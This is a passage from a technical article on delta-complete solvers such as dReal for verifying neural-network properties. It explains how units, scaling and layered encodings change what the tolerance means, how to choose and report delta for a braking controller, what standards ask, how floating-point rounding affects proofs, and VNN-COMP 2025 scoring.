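*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) applies the same idea to the errors of a trained network. Suppose the network V is trained to satisfy V̇ = −ω(x), where ω is a function such as ‖x‖² that is positive away from the target. If the training leaves an error of up to 0.001 everywhere, V may still rise near the target, where ω is below 0.001, so the most one can prove is a settling region. If the error is instead at most a fixed fraction of ω, such as a tenth, it shrinks at least as fast as the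 margin near the target. Then V̇ ≤ −0.9ω, and V falls everywhere except at the target. If the target is also known to be stable, which the linear part of the dynamics can often show, V is a true Lyapunov function.

The margin in the relative bound also shrinks to zero at the target, because the error and ω both vanish there. Liu first subtracts the network's value and slope at the target, so that the error has zero slope there. A bound on the error's second derivatives then shows that the error stays below the required fraction of ω within a radius of 0.1, and α,β-CROWN checks the relative bound directly outside that radius. The α,β-CROWN check became harder with a smaller radius, and the second-derivative check with a larger one. For a pendulum, the verified error was at most 0.0033 percent of ω, and verification took about two minutes.

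All the formal proofs with neural Lyapunov functions in these two 2026 papers are for systems with two state variables. For a ten-variable system in the anchored-network paper, Liu tested about a million random states. Roughly half fell inside the proposed region of attraction, and V̇ had the right sign at all of those. He describes this as numerical evidence, not a certificate. LyZNet had already proved convergence for the same system on a smaller region, using quadratic functions. It ran for more than 12 hours without an answer when it treated all ten variables together on a range of −10 to 10. After splitting the system into five pairs of variables, it finished in about two seconds.

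## How units and network layers change what the tolerance means

Liu's proofs for anchored networks work by dividing the inequality V̇ < 0 by quantities that are positive everywhere except at the target. Away from the target, the division doesn't change which states satisfy the inequality, but it changes what a tolerance of delta means, and so what a solver can prove. This happens because the delta-weakening applies to each constraint as written, which is why Gao and colleagues call it a "syntactic" perturbation.

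The simplest rewriting multiplies a constraint by a positive constant c. The inequality c·g(x) ≥ 0 holds for exactly the same inputs as g(x) ≥ 0. But its loosened version, c·g(x) ≥ −delta, amounts to

g(x) ≥ −delta/c.

Multiplying a constraint by 1,000 therefore has the same effect as dividing its delta by 1,000.

### The same limit in different units

Changing units is a multiplication of this kind. With delta at 0.001, a distance in kilometres gets a tolerance of one metre, and the same distance in metres gets one millimetre. Suppose that a car travelling at 20 metres per second is unsafe if the gap d to the car ahead is 10 metres or less. An engineer could write this condition in at least four ways:

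| Unsafe condition | Loosened by 0.001 | Largest gap that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| d ≤ 10, in metres | d ≤ 10.001 | 10.001 m |
| d ≤ 0.01, in kilometres | d ≤ 0.011 | 11 m |
| d/20 ≤ 0.5, in seconds | d/20 ≤ 0.501 | 10.02 m |
| d² ≤ 100, in square metres | d² ≤ 100.001 | 10.00005 m |

For the squared version, the tolerance also depends on the limit. With a limit of 10 metres, it is twenty times tighter than for the plain distance. With a limit of one centimetre, the loosened condition is d² ≤ 0.0011, which allows gaps of up to 3.3 centimetres.

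Scaling can even change which answers are correct. At t = 0.9641, the neuron's margin of about 0.00007 is below delta, so a solver may answer either unsat or delta-sat. Multiplying the constraint by 100 gives 100·tanh(x) − 96.41 ≥ 0 and raises the margin to about 0.007, so the solver must answer unsat. At t = 0.97, dividing the constraint by 10 shrinks the margin from 0.006 to 0.0006, so delta-sat also becomes a correct answer. Neither change alters the network, its inputs or its limits. An engineer who takes delta-sat as a sign of fragility may therefore be misreading an effect of the units.

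Lyapunov conditions also depend on the unit of time. For dx/dt = −x with V = x² and time in seconds, the loosened condition −2x² ≥ −0.001 holds within about 0.022 of the target. With time in milliseconds, V̇ is a thousand times smaller, so the loosened condition becomes −0.002x² ≥ −0.001 and holds within about 0.71. The scale of V is also arbitrary, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by ten gives another Lyapunov function, with a V̇ ten times as large.

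Hu and colleagues rescale each state to run from −1 to 1 before they train and verify a controller. They show that this doesn't change the value of V̇, so delta means the same thing for the condition on V̇. For a constraint on a state itself, however, a delta of 0.001 becomes a thousandth of the largest allowed value, which is 5 millimetres for a position that can reach 5 metres and 0.0005 radians for an angle that can reach half a radian.

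They train the controller to achieve V̇ ≤ −ε‖z‖², where z is the rescaled state, and warn that the solver may struggle if ε is below its tolerance, delta. But ε and delta are not directly comparable, because ε is multiplied by ‖z‖². If ε is 0.01 and delta is 0.001, ε is ten times delta, but at the edge of an excluded ball of radius 0.1 the condition only requires V̇ ≤ −0.0001, a margin one tenth of delta.

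dReal's formula-checking function takes a single delta, according to its documentation. In a formula about a drone, a delta of 0.001 therefore applies equally to metres, radians and volts, unless the engineer multiplies some constraints by constants to give them different tolerances.

### Scores and probabilities

A classifier's last layer computes a raw score for each class, and another function turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the first is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the first class's score minus the second's.

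Suppose a network must give the class "clear road" a probability p below 0.0001 on a set of images that all show an obstacle. The unsafe formula is satisfied if some image in the set has p ≥ 0.0001. With a delta of 0.001, the loosened condition is p ≥ −0.0009. Every image satisfies it, because a probability can't be negative. Delta-sat is therefore a correct answer for any network, even one that never gives "clear road" a probability above one in a billion.

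The same limit expressed as a score is s ≥ −9.2102. Loosening it by the tolerance gives s ≥ −9.2112, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0000999. This lowers the probability limit by about 0.1 percent, whereas the same tolerance applied directly to the probability was ten times the limit. The slope of p as a function of s is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. A tolerance on the score is therefore at least about four times as strict as the same tolerance on the probability, and much stricter when p is close to 0 or 1.

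The choice matters even more if an engineer mistakenly lets the solver loosen the property itself. A network that gives "clear road" a probability of 0.0011, eleven times the limit, would then pass.

Scores have no fixed scale. If all the weights and biases in the last layer are multiplied by 10, each image's highest-scoring class stays the same, but the gaps between scores become ten times as large. A delta of 0.001 is then ten times stricter as a tolerance for determining which class scores highest.

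### One expression or one equation per layer

A formula can describe a three-layer network as one nested expression, f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where each f computes a layer's outputs from the previous layer's. The only constraint is then the property, such as f₃(f₂(f₁(x))) ≥ t in the unsafe formula, and delta loosens only that. Alternatively, the formula can give each layer its own variables and equations:

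h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁), y = f₃(h₂), and y ≥ t.

Delta now loosens all four lines, so the layer variables no longer have to match what the network computes.

Unsat is equally reliable in both encodings. Before loosening, the equations determine the value of each layer variable, so the two formulas have solutions for exactly the same inputs, and refuting either one proves the property. Delta-sat, however, can mean something quite different in each encoding.

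Let eₖ be the largest amount by which a variable in layer k can differ from its neuron's true value for the same input.

1. Loosening doesn't affect the input x, so the first layer's variables can be off only by their own tolerance: e₁ ≤ delta.
2. Each later layer receives values that are off by up to eₖ₋₁. This changes its result by at most Lₖ·eₖ₋₁, where Lₖ bounds how much layer k magnifies a change.
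3. The layer's own equation adds up to delta, so eₖ ≤ Lₖ·eₖ₋₁ + delta.

Lₖ is the largest absolute row sum of the layer's weight matrix, multiplied by the steepest slope of the activation function. Each row holds one neuron's incoming weights, and its absolute row sum is the total of their absolute values. For a neuron with weights 2, −2 and 1, that total is 5. The steepest slope is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. A layer without an activation function uses a factor of 1.

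For three layers with L₂ = L₃ = 5, the recursion gives

e₁ ≤ delta, e₂ ≤ 5·delta + delta = 6·delta, e₃ ≤ 5·6·delta + delta = 31·delta.

The amplification factor, which multiplies delta to give a bound on the error, is 31 for the output. It is 32 for the property, because loosening the property to y ≥ t − delta adds one more delta. A delta-sat answer may therefore come from an input whose true output is 32 delta below the threshold, or 0.032 when delta is 0.001.

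A network with one neuron per layer comes very close to this bound. Let h₁ = tanh(x), h₂ = tanh(5h₁) and y = 5h₂, with x between −2 and 0. The largest output is 0, at x = 0, so with a threshold of 0.02 the property holds with a margin of 0.02. Even when loosened, the nested formula has no solution, so a delta-complete solver must return unsat. In the layered formula, the solver may keep x = 0 and set h₁ to 0.001, h₂ to about 0.006 and y to about 0.031. Each equation is off by at most 0.001 and y is above the threshold, so delta-sat is a correct result.

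The amplification factor for the property grows quickly with depth if the layers magnify changes:

| L in every layer after the first | 3 layers | 6 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| 1.25 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 34.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,907 | 2,441,407 |

The middle row is for sigmoid layers with the same weights as the tanh layers in the last row. For six tanh layers and delta = 0.001, the bound is about 3.9. A tanh output only ranges from −1 to 1, so the bound no longer narrows down which inputs could have led to delta-sat. As depth and weights grow, a delta-sat answer can therefore become almost useless for learning about the network.

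These numbers are worst cases because they assume that every layer errs by the full delta in the most harmful direction and that every neuron is at its steepest point. Errors that raise one neuron often lower another, and tanh flattens out for large inputs. If x is between 1 and 2 in the one-neuron-per-layer network, errors in h₁ barely affect the output, and the factor for the property falls from 32 to about 7.

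Splitting the network into more equations adds more error. Some encodings use one equation for a neuron's weighted sum and another for its activation. With this encoding, three tanh layers and L₂ = L₃ = 5, the errors after the three layers are 2, 12 and 62 delta, and the factor for the property is 63.

This could affect a real query, such as one about the lane-marker network that Serrano and colleagues studied. Their formula joins the decoder to the network that estimates distance. The combined network has, in order, two dense layers of 64 neurons, a step that enlarges the result to an image, an averaging step, another dense layer of 64 neurons and a single output. Averaging doesn't magnify errors. In the enlarging step, each pixel depends on only one earlier neuron through a single weight, and the pixel's sigmoid reduces the effect of that weight to at most a quarter.

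Suppose the weights in the dense layers and the output average 0.1 in size, so the sizes of each neuron's weights add up to 6.4, and the enlarging step has a factor of 1. With one equation per step, the errors after successive steps are at most 1, 7.4, 8.4, 9.4, 61 and 392 delta. At delta = 0.001, the last is 0.39 metres, more than the 0.25 metres of error the property allows. The bound then can't rule out delta-sat in any cell, however accurate the network is. With the nested encoding, the tolerance on the estimate would be one millimetre.

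An engineer might still prefer the layered encoding because it is shorter. The nested expression repeats every neuron of one layer inside every neuron of the next, unless the software stores repeated parts only once. But the layered encoding gives each neuron a variable, which adds dimensions to the search, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Huang, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Branching Heuristics in Interval Constraint Propagation for Satisfiability*, tested several rules for choosing which variable to split. With its standard rule, dReal solved 90 percent of 11,789 benchmarks within five minutes each. Of 896 benchmarks with more than seven variables, it solved only 33 percent, even with half an hour for each. They also note that splitting on a variable that doesn't affect the answer can double the running time. But they excluded one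 family of benchmarks with many variables from the 896 because pruning alone solved them. Pruning might also handle a network's hidden variables easily, since the inputs determine them.

### Delta and the width of a box

In the algorithm that Gao and colleagues analyse, the solver stops splitting a box when every side is shorter than a number ε, which they derive from delta. Huang and colleagues likewise describe ε as "some computable factor of δ". A box must be so small that no function in the formula changes by delta or more across it, so the steepest function sets ε for the whole formula. When delta is 0.001, any width below 0.001 works for tanh(x) = 0.5, because the slope of tanh is never more than 1. The function 5·tanh(5·tanh(x)) has a slope of up to 25, so the box width must be below 0.00004.

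Hu and colleagues instead describe delta as the box width at which splitting stops, and Serrano and colleagues describe it in much the same way. This confuses how precisely a possible violation is located with how close it comes to violating the property. In Hu and colleagues' rescaled coordinates, a box of width 0.001 covers 1/2,000 of each state's range. If V̇ changes by 50 for each unit of a state, it can vary by 0.05 across that box, which is 50 times a delta of 0.001. Where a function is flat, a wide box can be precise enough. For example, tanh(x) changes by less than 0.0001 between x = 5 and x = 6.

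### How dReal applies its precision setting

dReal's default precision is 0.001, according to its list of command-line options. Zufferey's (2016) slides about the solver identify this setting as delta and show that the input file can also set it, for example to 0.1. Knowing that somebody ran dReal is therefore not enough to know which delta they used.

dReal's documentation for version 4 describes a stopping rule that doesn't use box width at all. For each box, dReal uses interval arithmetic to compute the range of every constraint's expression. There are three possible outcomes:

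- If some constraint cannot hold anywhere in the box, dReal discards the box.
- If every constraint either holds throughout the box or has a range no wider than delta, dReal answers delta-sat.
- Otherwise, dReal splits the box along a variable from a constraint whose range is too wide.

The sin(x) + cos(y) = z example in dReal's documentation fits this rule. dReal returns intervals for x, y and z that are about 0.00035, 0.00069 and 0.00044 wide. Over that box, the difference between the two sides of the equation varies by about 0.00088, just under the delta of 0.001. Each interval is also narrower than 0.001, so the example would fit a rule about box width too.

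dReal's rule is stricter than the definition of delta-sat. By definition, a point is good enough if it comes within delta of satisfying every constraint. In dReal, the computed range of each constraint must also include a value that satisfies it, because otherwise dReal would have discarded the box. If such a range is no wider than delta, every point in the box satisfies the loosened constraint, so the answer is still correct.

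This makes the "clear road" example less troubling in practice. dReal can return delta-sat only if the computed range of p over some box reaches 0.0001 and is no wider than 0.001. A range from 0 to 0.0008 would qualify. If p never exceeds one in a billion and the bounds are reasonably tight, dReal returns unsat, although the definition would also allow delta-sat. The rule still doesn't prevent spurious witnesses. For the single neuron at t = 0.9640, the box from 1.99 to 2 passes, although only the last 4 percent of it violates the property.

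dReal may also treat some constraints more strictly than the definition does. Its documentation describes a step that applies an assertion directly to the box where possible. This probably covers simple bounds such as x ≤ 10, which dReal would then enforce exactly. Under the definition, a bound written as a constraint becomes x ≤ 10.001. In the layered encoding, the condition y ≥ t is also a bound on one variable, so it may escape loosening too, reducing the worst-case factor from 32 to 31.

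dReal also replaces if-then-else expressions with new variables, which can have the opposite effect. A ReLU written as "if z is positive then z, else 0" may get its own equations even inside a nested expression, and each equation can add an error.

The stopping rule also reduces the amplification across layers. In the network with one neuron per layer, the equation y = 5h₂ has a range no wider than 0.001 only if the interval for h₂ is no wider than 0.0002. The range must also include zero, so some values in the box satisfy the equation exactly, and the solver cannot shift a whole layer by delta. If the interval bounds are nearly exact, as they should be for such simple expressions, dReal can return delta-sat only for thresholds up to about 0.006, although the definition allows it up to almost 0.032. At a threshold of 0.02, dReal should therefore return unsat even with the layered encoding.

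The errors still multiply with depth. For six layers with a factor of 5 each, the same calculation gives an amplification factor of at most 651, compared with 3,907 under the definition.

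## Choosing and reporting the tolerance

A delta of 0.001 can be harmless in one formula and larger than the margin in another, so an engineer must choose it for each formula. The error that the system should tolerate belongs in the formula itself, although Gao and colleagues advise matching delta to it. Once the formula includes that error, delta only has to be small enough for the solver to reach a proof.

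### A braking controller

Suppose a network controls a car's acceleration. It takes as input the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Its output ranges from −10 to 10 m/s², where positive values mean braking. When the gap is between 50 and 150 metres and is closing at no more than 5 metres per second, the output must stay below 3.0 m/s², because a driver behind might not react in time to harder braking.

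The engineer should write this limit in m/s², the unit in which people can judge whether an error matters. Many networks produce a raw output between −1 and 1, which the software then multiplies by 10. If the formula stated the limit for the raw output, a delta of 0.001 would become 0.01 m/s² after the multiplication.

The engineer next estimates the margin by running the network on many allowed inputs. The largest output found is 2.80, which suggests a margin of 0.20. The true margin may be smaller, because the sample may have missed the worst input, but it cannot be larger. If the output peaks in a region that covers one ten-thousandth of the inputs, 10,000 random samples have a 37 percent chance of missing it. An optimiser that climbs from the best samples will usually get closer to the maximum, though it can get stuck on a lower peak. LinSyn could rely on a local optimiser because a single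 activation function typically has few peaks and dips, whereas a whole network can have many.

The engineer then subtracts the error budget from the limit. If the budget for errors in the brakes and the arithmetic is 0.05, the engineer must prove that the output stays below 2.95. The unsafe formula is true if some allowed input gives an output of 2.95 or more. The same formula can account for sensor errors by covering a wider range of inputs. If the gap sensor can be off by 0.2 metres, the formula should cover readings from 49.8 to 150.2 metres.

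The margin that remains is 2.95 − 2.80 = 0.15. Suppose that the formula has one equation per layer and the amplification factor is 32. Then 32 times delta must be less than 0.15, so delta must be below about 0.0047. That would be enough if 2.80 were the true maximum. As the true maximum is probably higher, delta should be well below 0.0047:

| Delta | 32 × delta | A delta-complete solver must answer unsat if the true maximum is below |
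|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 2.63 |
| 0.004 | 0.128 | 2.822 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 2.918 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 2.9468 |

With a delta of 0.01, the sampled output of 2.80 rules out any guarantee of an answer. With 0.004, an answer is guaranteed only if sampling missed the maximum by less than 0.022. A delta of 0.001 allows for a miss of up to 0.118, so it is a reasonable first choice. If the formula described the network as one nested expression, the factor would be 1 and any delta comfortably below 0.15 would do.

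Setting delta to the error budget of 0.05 and keeping the limit at 3.0 would have worked badly. Since 32 × 0.05 = 1.6, the solver could have returned delta-sat for any controller whose output reaches 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4. An unsat result would have proved only that the output stays below 3.0, with no margin for errors in the brakes.

A mistake in the estimated margin or the amplification factor can keep the engineer from getting a proof, but it can't make a proof wrong. A mistake in the error budget can. If the brakes can be off by 0.1 instead of 0.05, an unsat answer at 2.95 no longer shows that the car stays below 3.0. The engineer should therefore take the most care with the error budget and the range of inputs.

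Sometimes no delta will work. If sampling finds an output of 2.97, the network already breaks the stricter limit, so the engineer has to retrain it, narrow the inputs or find better brakes. For conditions whose margin shrinks to zero, such as those for a Lyapunov function, the engineer has to change the formula first.

### A percentage of the output range

Setting delta to a fixed share of the output range can make delta too large. The braking controller's range is 20 m/s², so a share of 0.1 percent would give a delta of 0.02. Multiplied by 32, that is 0.64, more than four times the remaining margin.

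A smaller percentage doesn't fix the rule. At 0.01 percent, delta is 0.002 and the amplified error is 0.064. That error is small enough here but would be too large if the biggest output were 2.90. But if the limit were 8.0 instead of 3.0, even the 0.1 percent rule would give a delta about eight times smaller than necessary.

The output range covers everything the controller could command in any situation, whereas the margin is how close it comes to this limit on these inputs. Fitting stronger brakes and extending the range to ±12 would raise a delta set as a percentage of that range by a fifth, even if the network behaved as before on a clear road. A percentage is fine for a first trial run, before anyone has estimated the margin.

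### Lowering delta until the solver decides

After a delta-sat answer, an engineer can divide delta by ten and run the solver again. If the property is a single constraint with a positive margin, the solver must return unsat once delta is below the margin. For the neuron tanh(x) at t = 0.9641, this takes at most two reductions from a starting delta of 0.001. A real violation gives delta-sat at every delta, and if the maximum is exactly at the limit, reducing delta never settles the question.

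The property may still be true by a margin smaller than any delta tried, even if every run returns delta-sat. But the witnesses become more informative as delta shrinks. At t = 0.9640, the share of real violations among the inputs that satisfy the loosened constraint rises from 3 percent at delta = 0.001 to 22 percent at 0.0001, 73 percent at 0.00001 and 97 percent at 0.000001. Evaluating the witness after each run is likely to expose the violation long before delta reaches 0.000001.

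Each delta-sat result also puts an upper limit on the margin. If the solver returns delta-sat for the braking controller at delta = 0.001, some allowed input produces an output of at least 2.95 − 0.032 = 2.918, so the sampled maximum of 2.80 was at least 0.118 too low.

The engineer can learn more by moving the threshold than by lowering delta. Suppose that, with delta at 0.0001, the solver returns unsat for a threshold of 2.86 and delta-sat for 2.84. These two runs prove that the true maximum is between 2.8368 and 2.86, which replaces the estimate from sampling. The engineer can then report a proven limit of 2.86, which leaves 0.14 for errors.

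Refinement should stop when the amplified delta is too small to matter physically. At delta = 10⁻⁶, delta-sat means the output either reaches the stricter limit or comes within 0.000032 m/s² of it. No car's brakes are that accurate, so changing the design would achieve more than another run with a smaller delta.

### What a smaller delta costs

The procedure in Gao and colleagues' decidability proof shows how much computation a small delta can require in the worst case. It checks every point of a grid, and a smaller delta requires a finer grid. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and no function in the formula changes faster than its inputs, the grid spacing is about a quarter of delta. A delta of 0.001 then needs roughly 4,000 points per input, which makes about 16 million points for two inputs and 4 × 10²¹ for six. Dividing delta by ten multiplies the two-input total by 100 and the six-input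 total by a million.

Solvers that split boxes usually do much better, because they can discard a large region at once. If the search goes straight to a box that gives delta-sat, making delta ten times smaller adds only three or four halvings per variable. The search is slow when the solver has to split many boxes close to the limit before it can discard them or stop.

Lowering delta may not slow down a successful proof. As Paulsen and Wang explain, delta controls how often dReal subdivides the inputs before it stops trying to prove unsat. A run that ended in unsat never reached that point, so repeating it with a smaller delta should discard about the same boxes in about the same time. Most of the extra computation goes to queries that would otherwise have ended in delta-sat.

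There are few measurements of how delta affects verification time. Paulsen and Wang write that a smaller delta generally means longer verification. They used 10⁻⁷ and suggest that a larger value might have been faster, but they give no timings for other values. On the benchmarks of Gallego-Hernández and colleagues, which don't involve neural networks, dReal gave almost the same results at 10⁻⁹ as at 0.001, so few formulas can have timed out because of the smaller value.

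For networks, even one round can be slow. The lane-marker experiment by Serrano and colleagues averaged about half an hour of elapsed time per cell, and cells with counterexamples finished faster than cells with proofs. Rerunning the 126 unknown cells at the average pace would take more than 65 hours for each new delta. Dividing those cells into smaller ones might be a better use of the time, since a failure near one corner would no longer leave the whole cell undecided.

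Computer arithmetic sets a lower limit on delta too. Near 3, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a solver that computes with them cannot use a delta of 10⁻¹⁶.

### Choosing delta after seeing the answers

An engineer can try ten values of delta and report only the one that gave unsat, as long as the claim is that no allowed input breaks the property. An unsat answer is a proof, so failed attempts at other values don't weaken it, whereas a single success among twenty statistical tests could be due to chance. LinSyn likewise uses whichever line dReal finally proves, however many earlier ones failed.

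Software bugs are an exception. Suppose a solver wrongly returns unsat in one of every thousand runs on a formula that has a solution, and these errors are independent across settings. Someone who tries 50 settings and stops at the first unsat has about a 5 percent chance of getting a false proof. An unsat answer that follows many failed attempts is worth confirming with a separate proof checker or a different solver.

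Choosing delta selectively does harm when the claim rests on delta-sat. Suppose the solver times out on the braking controller at delta = 0.001, and the engineer raises delta to 0.1 to get an answer. The amplified error is now 3.2, so delta-sat is correct for any controller whose output reaches −0.25, including one that never brakes on a clear road. Reporting the controller as fragile on this basis would be meaningless. Saying that the solver "settled" the query would be just as misleading, for instance when comparing how many queries different tools can finish.

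Raising delta does more harm in a search for a controller setting that works for every input, because it relaxes the safety limit itself. With a large enough delta, almost any setting passes.

Choosing delta selectively also magnifies the mistake of reading unsat as proof of a margin as large as delta. If the solver returns unsat at 0.001 and again at 0.1, the second run proves nothing new, but someone making this mistake could report a margin a hundred times larger.

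Changing the formula between runs, unlike changing delta, can change what an unsat result proves. Suppose the controller's true maximum is 2.96, so the solver can never prove the limit of 2.95. If the engineer cuts the error budget from 0.05 to 0.02, the limit rises to 2.98 and the solver returns unsat. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover errors of 0.05 in the brakes. Someone could also shrink the range of gaps until the proof succeeds, or leave out the properties that failed. To prevent this, engineers should fix the properties, the inputs and the error budget before the first run and explain any later change, though they can leave delta open.

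### What a claim should state

A reader needs enough detail to tell what the solver proved and what it left unresolved. The entries below describe an invented set of runs on the braking controller, with the inputs divided into 20 regions.

| Item | Entry for the braking controller |
|---|---|
| Formula | Some gap from 49.8 to 150.2 m and closing speed from 0 to 5 m/s give an output of at least 2.95 |
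| Units | Metres, metres per second and m/s² |
| Encoding | One equation per layer; amplification factor 32 |
| Delta | 0.001, with the solver's name and version |
| Error budget | 0.05 m/s² for brakes and arithmetic; 0.2 m for the gap sensor |
| Excluded regions | None |
| Answers | 18 regions unsat, one delta-sat, one without an answer |
| Witness checks | The network's output at the one witness is 2.93, so the witness is spurious |
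| Timeouts | One region, after an hour |

The correct summary is that the property holds in 18 regions and is undetermined in two. Reporting that "dReal verified the controller with a tolerance of 0.001" would omit the two undetermined regions and wrongly imply that the tolerance weakens the other 18 proofs.

Which entries matter depends on the solver's answer. For an unsat answer, the formula, its units, the error budget and any excluded region determine what the proof covers. Delta and the encoding help others repeat the run, but the proof holds without them. For a delta-sat answer, delta and the encoding are essential, because without them readers can't tell how close the witness comes to a violation.

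Serrano and colleagues list delta among the parameters of their method but don't give its value. This omission doesn't affect their 218 proofs, but it makes the 126 unknown cells hard to interpret, because a reader can't tell whether the network nearly fails there or delta was too large. Paulsen and Wang give delta and every other constant they add to a line, so a reader can reconstruct exactly what dReal checked.

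### What standards ask of formal evidence

The main international standard on this subject is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (ISO/IEC, 2023). According to the standard, a formal method yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. An unsat answer is a proof, but a delta-sat answer is inconclusive until someone confirms a violation, so a tool that reports every delta-sat answer as a counterexample doesn't fit this scheme.

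For stability properties, which concern how far the output changes as the inputs vary, ISO/IEC requires a criterion to define at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. The criterion must apply to the whole set of inputs, not just to examples. The sampled maximum of 2.80 would therefore not be enough for a similar claim about the braking controller, and a proof that excludes a region covers only the remaining inputs. The criterion need not state a delta or an encoding. That is reasonable for a proof, but a reader needs both to interpret an undecided case.

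ISO/IEC also requires that networks compared by such a criterion perform the same task, and that the criterion be used to prove the same objective over the same inputs. If the comparison counts how many regions a solver could prove, it should also use the same delta and time limit, or one network may look better only because its solver ran longer.

European aviation guidance on AI is still changing. Issue 2 of the concept paper on AI from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) dates from March 2024. The agency proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, a common way to train neural controllers. ED-324, the industry's process standard for aircraft products that contain AI, has taken longer. EUROCAE, the European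 body that writes standards for aviation electronics, asked for comments on a draft by mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, give the end of 2026 as the planned publication date (*AI-based Tooling*, 2026).

The conference paper calls for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operating domain, and for a clear link from that evidence to the safety assessment, but it doesn't mention solver tolerances. The error budget can provide much of this link, because it connects a proof about the network to the errors of the real brakes and sensors. EASA also suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The evidence for the braking controller doesn't yet cover two of the 20 regions.

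Formal proofs are one accepted kind of evidence here, though not a complete solution. In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded that formal methods can assess the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of machine-learning models for some certification objectives. They demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, for use in maintenance on the ground. They found that the tools need further development to handle larger models.

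EASA's conference paper has a rule for AI-based tools that is also relevant to solvers, although dReal isn't AI-based. If an organisation relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without independently verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Qualification may be unnecessary if somebody fully and independently verifies the output. By the same reasoning, an engineer who accepts dReal's unsat answer without checking it should have evidence that dReal is reliable. A separate program that checks the proof would reduce the need for that evidence.

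## Whether the proof covers the network that runs

Even a correct unsat answer proves something only about the real-valued model. A car or drone runs the deployed network, which rounds its numbers to fit a particular chip. Defenders of delta-sat argue that real systems only approximately match their models, but this also counts against exact proofs from solvers with no tolerance.

### Rounding and the order of addition

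Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds the result of each operation to fit. The 64-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but not 2⁵³ + 1, because just above 2⁵³ it has room only for even numbers. This affects the sum

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³.

In double precision, a processor that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and gets 0. If it subtracts before adding 1, it gets the correct answer, 1. A processor that keeps intermediate results in a wider format gets 1 in either order.

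Every neuron adds up many weighted inputs, so the order of addition affects its output. Graphics chips split a long sum among parallel units, and the split varies with the chip and software version. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different functions on two machines, and neither is guaranteed to match the function in the proof.

The differences are usually small. The braking controller's largest sampled output was 2.80, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers near that value are about 0.0000002 apart. Even a thousand errors of that size would add up to at most about 0.0002, while the remaining margin is 0.15. But chips designed for AI often use shorter formats. In the common 16-bit format BFloat16, neighbouring numbers near 2.80 are about 0.016 apart, which is a tenth of the margin. And when large numbers nearly cancel, as in the sum above, the error can be as large as the answer.

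Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found that a verifier's soundness for the real-valued model does not imply soundness for the deployed network. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* adds that few of the verifiers that claim soundness deal rigorously with floating-point arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends writing each specification once, in a single language, and compiling it for both training and verification. That would keep the two versions of a property consistent, but a proof in real numbers would still not account for rounding errors.

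### Verifying the code itself

One way to close the gap is to prove the property for the program that runs, using the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well existing tools can do this for networks written in C.

They show the problem with SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit arithmetic, the output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. 32-bit numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so when the processor adds 1 to the larger input in the denominator, it can't represent the sum exactly and rounds it up. This makes the denominator slightly too large, so the quotient is slightly too small.

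A real-valued verifier would correctly prove that the model's output never falls as the input rises. A drop of 0.00000006 in the network that runs refutes this property, though a drop that small would rarely affect a machine. Neighbouring inputs give almost equal outputs, so the property has practically no margin to absorb rounding.

Such failures are common. Manino and colleagues checked 58 textbook properties of functions such as exp and sine against every possible 32-bit input, and 16 of them failed. 13 of 57 similar properties of activation functions also failed. Functions like exp can return different results in different C libraries, so a proof about the code also has to specify the library.

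The full benchmark has 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and the correct answer for each is known. On average, eight leading software verifiers gave the right answer for 11 percent of the programs, a wrong answer for 3 percent, and no verdict on the rest, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. Manino and colleagues conclude that these tools cannot reliably check more than one layer at a time, whereas verifiers that treat the network as real-valued can sometimes handle more than a million neurons.

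For most networks, engineers have to prove that the real-valued model satisfies the property with some margin, and show separately that rounding errors stay within that margin.

### How a competition scored near misses

At the verification contest VNN-COMP in 2025, the organisers reran the tools' counterexamples. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so a violation found on one machine could disappear on another.

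The organisers therefore scored the contest twice. The official ranking used zero tolerance, so a counterexample had to break the property when they ran it. The alternative also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶. These are the results for the main track:

| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, 10⁻⁶ | Credited proofs, zero tolerance | Credited proofs, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
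| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 747 | 728 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 810 | 810 |
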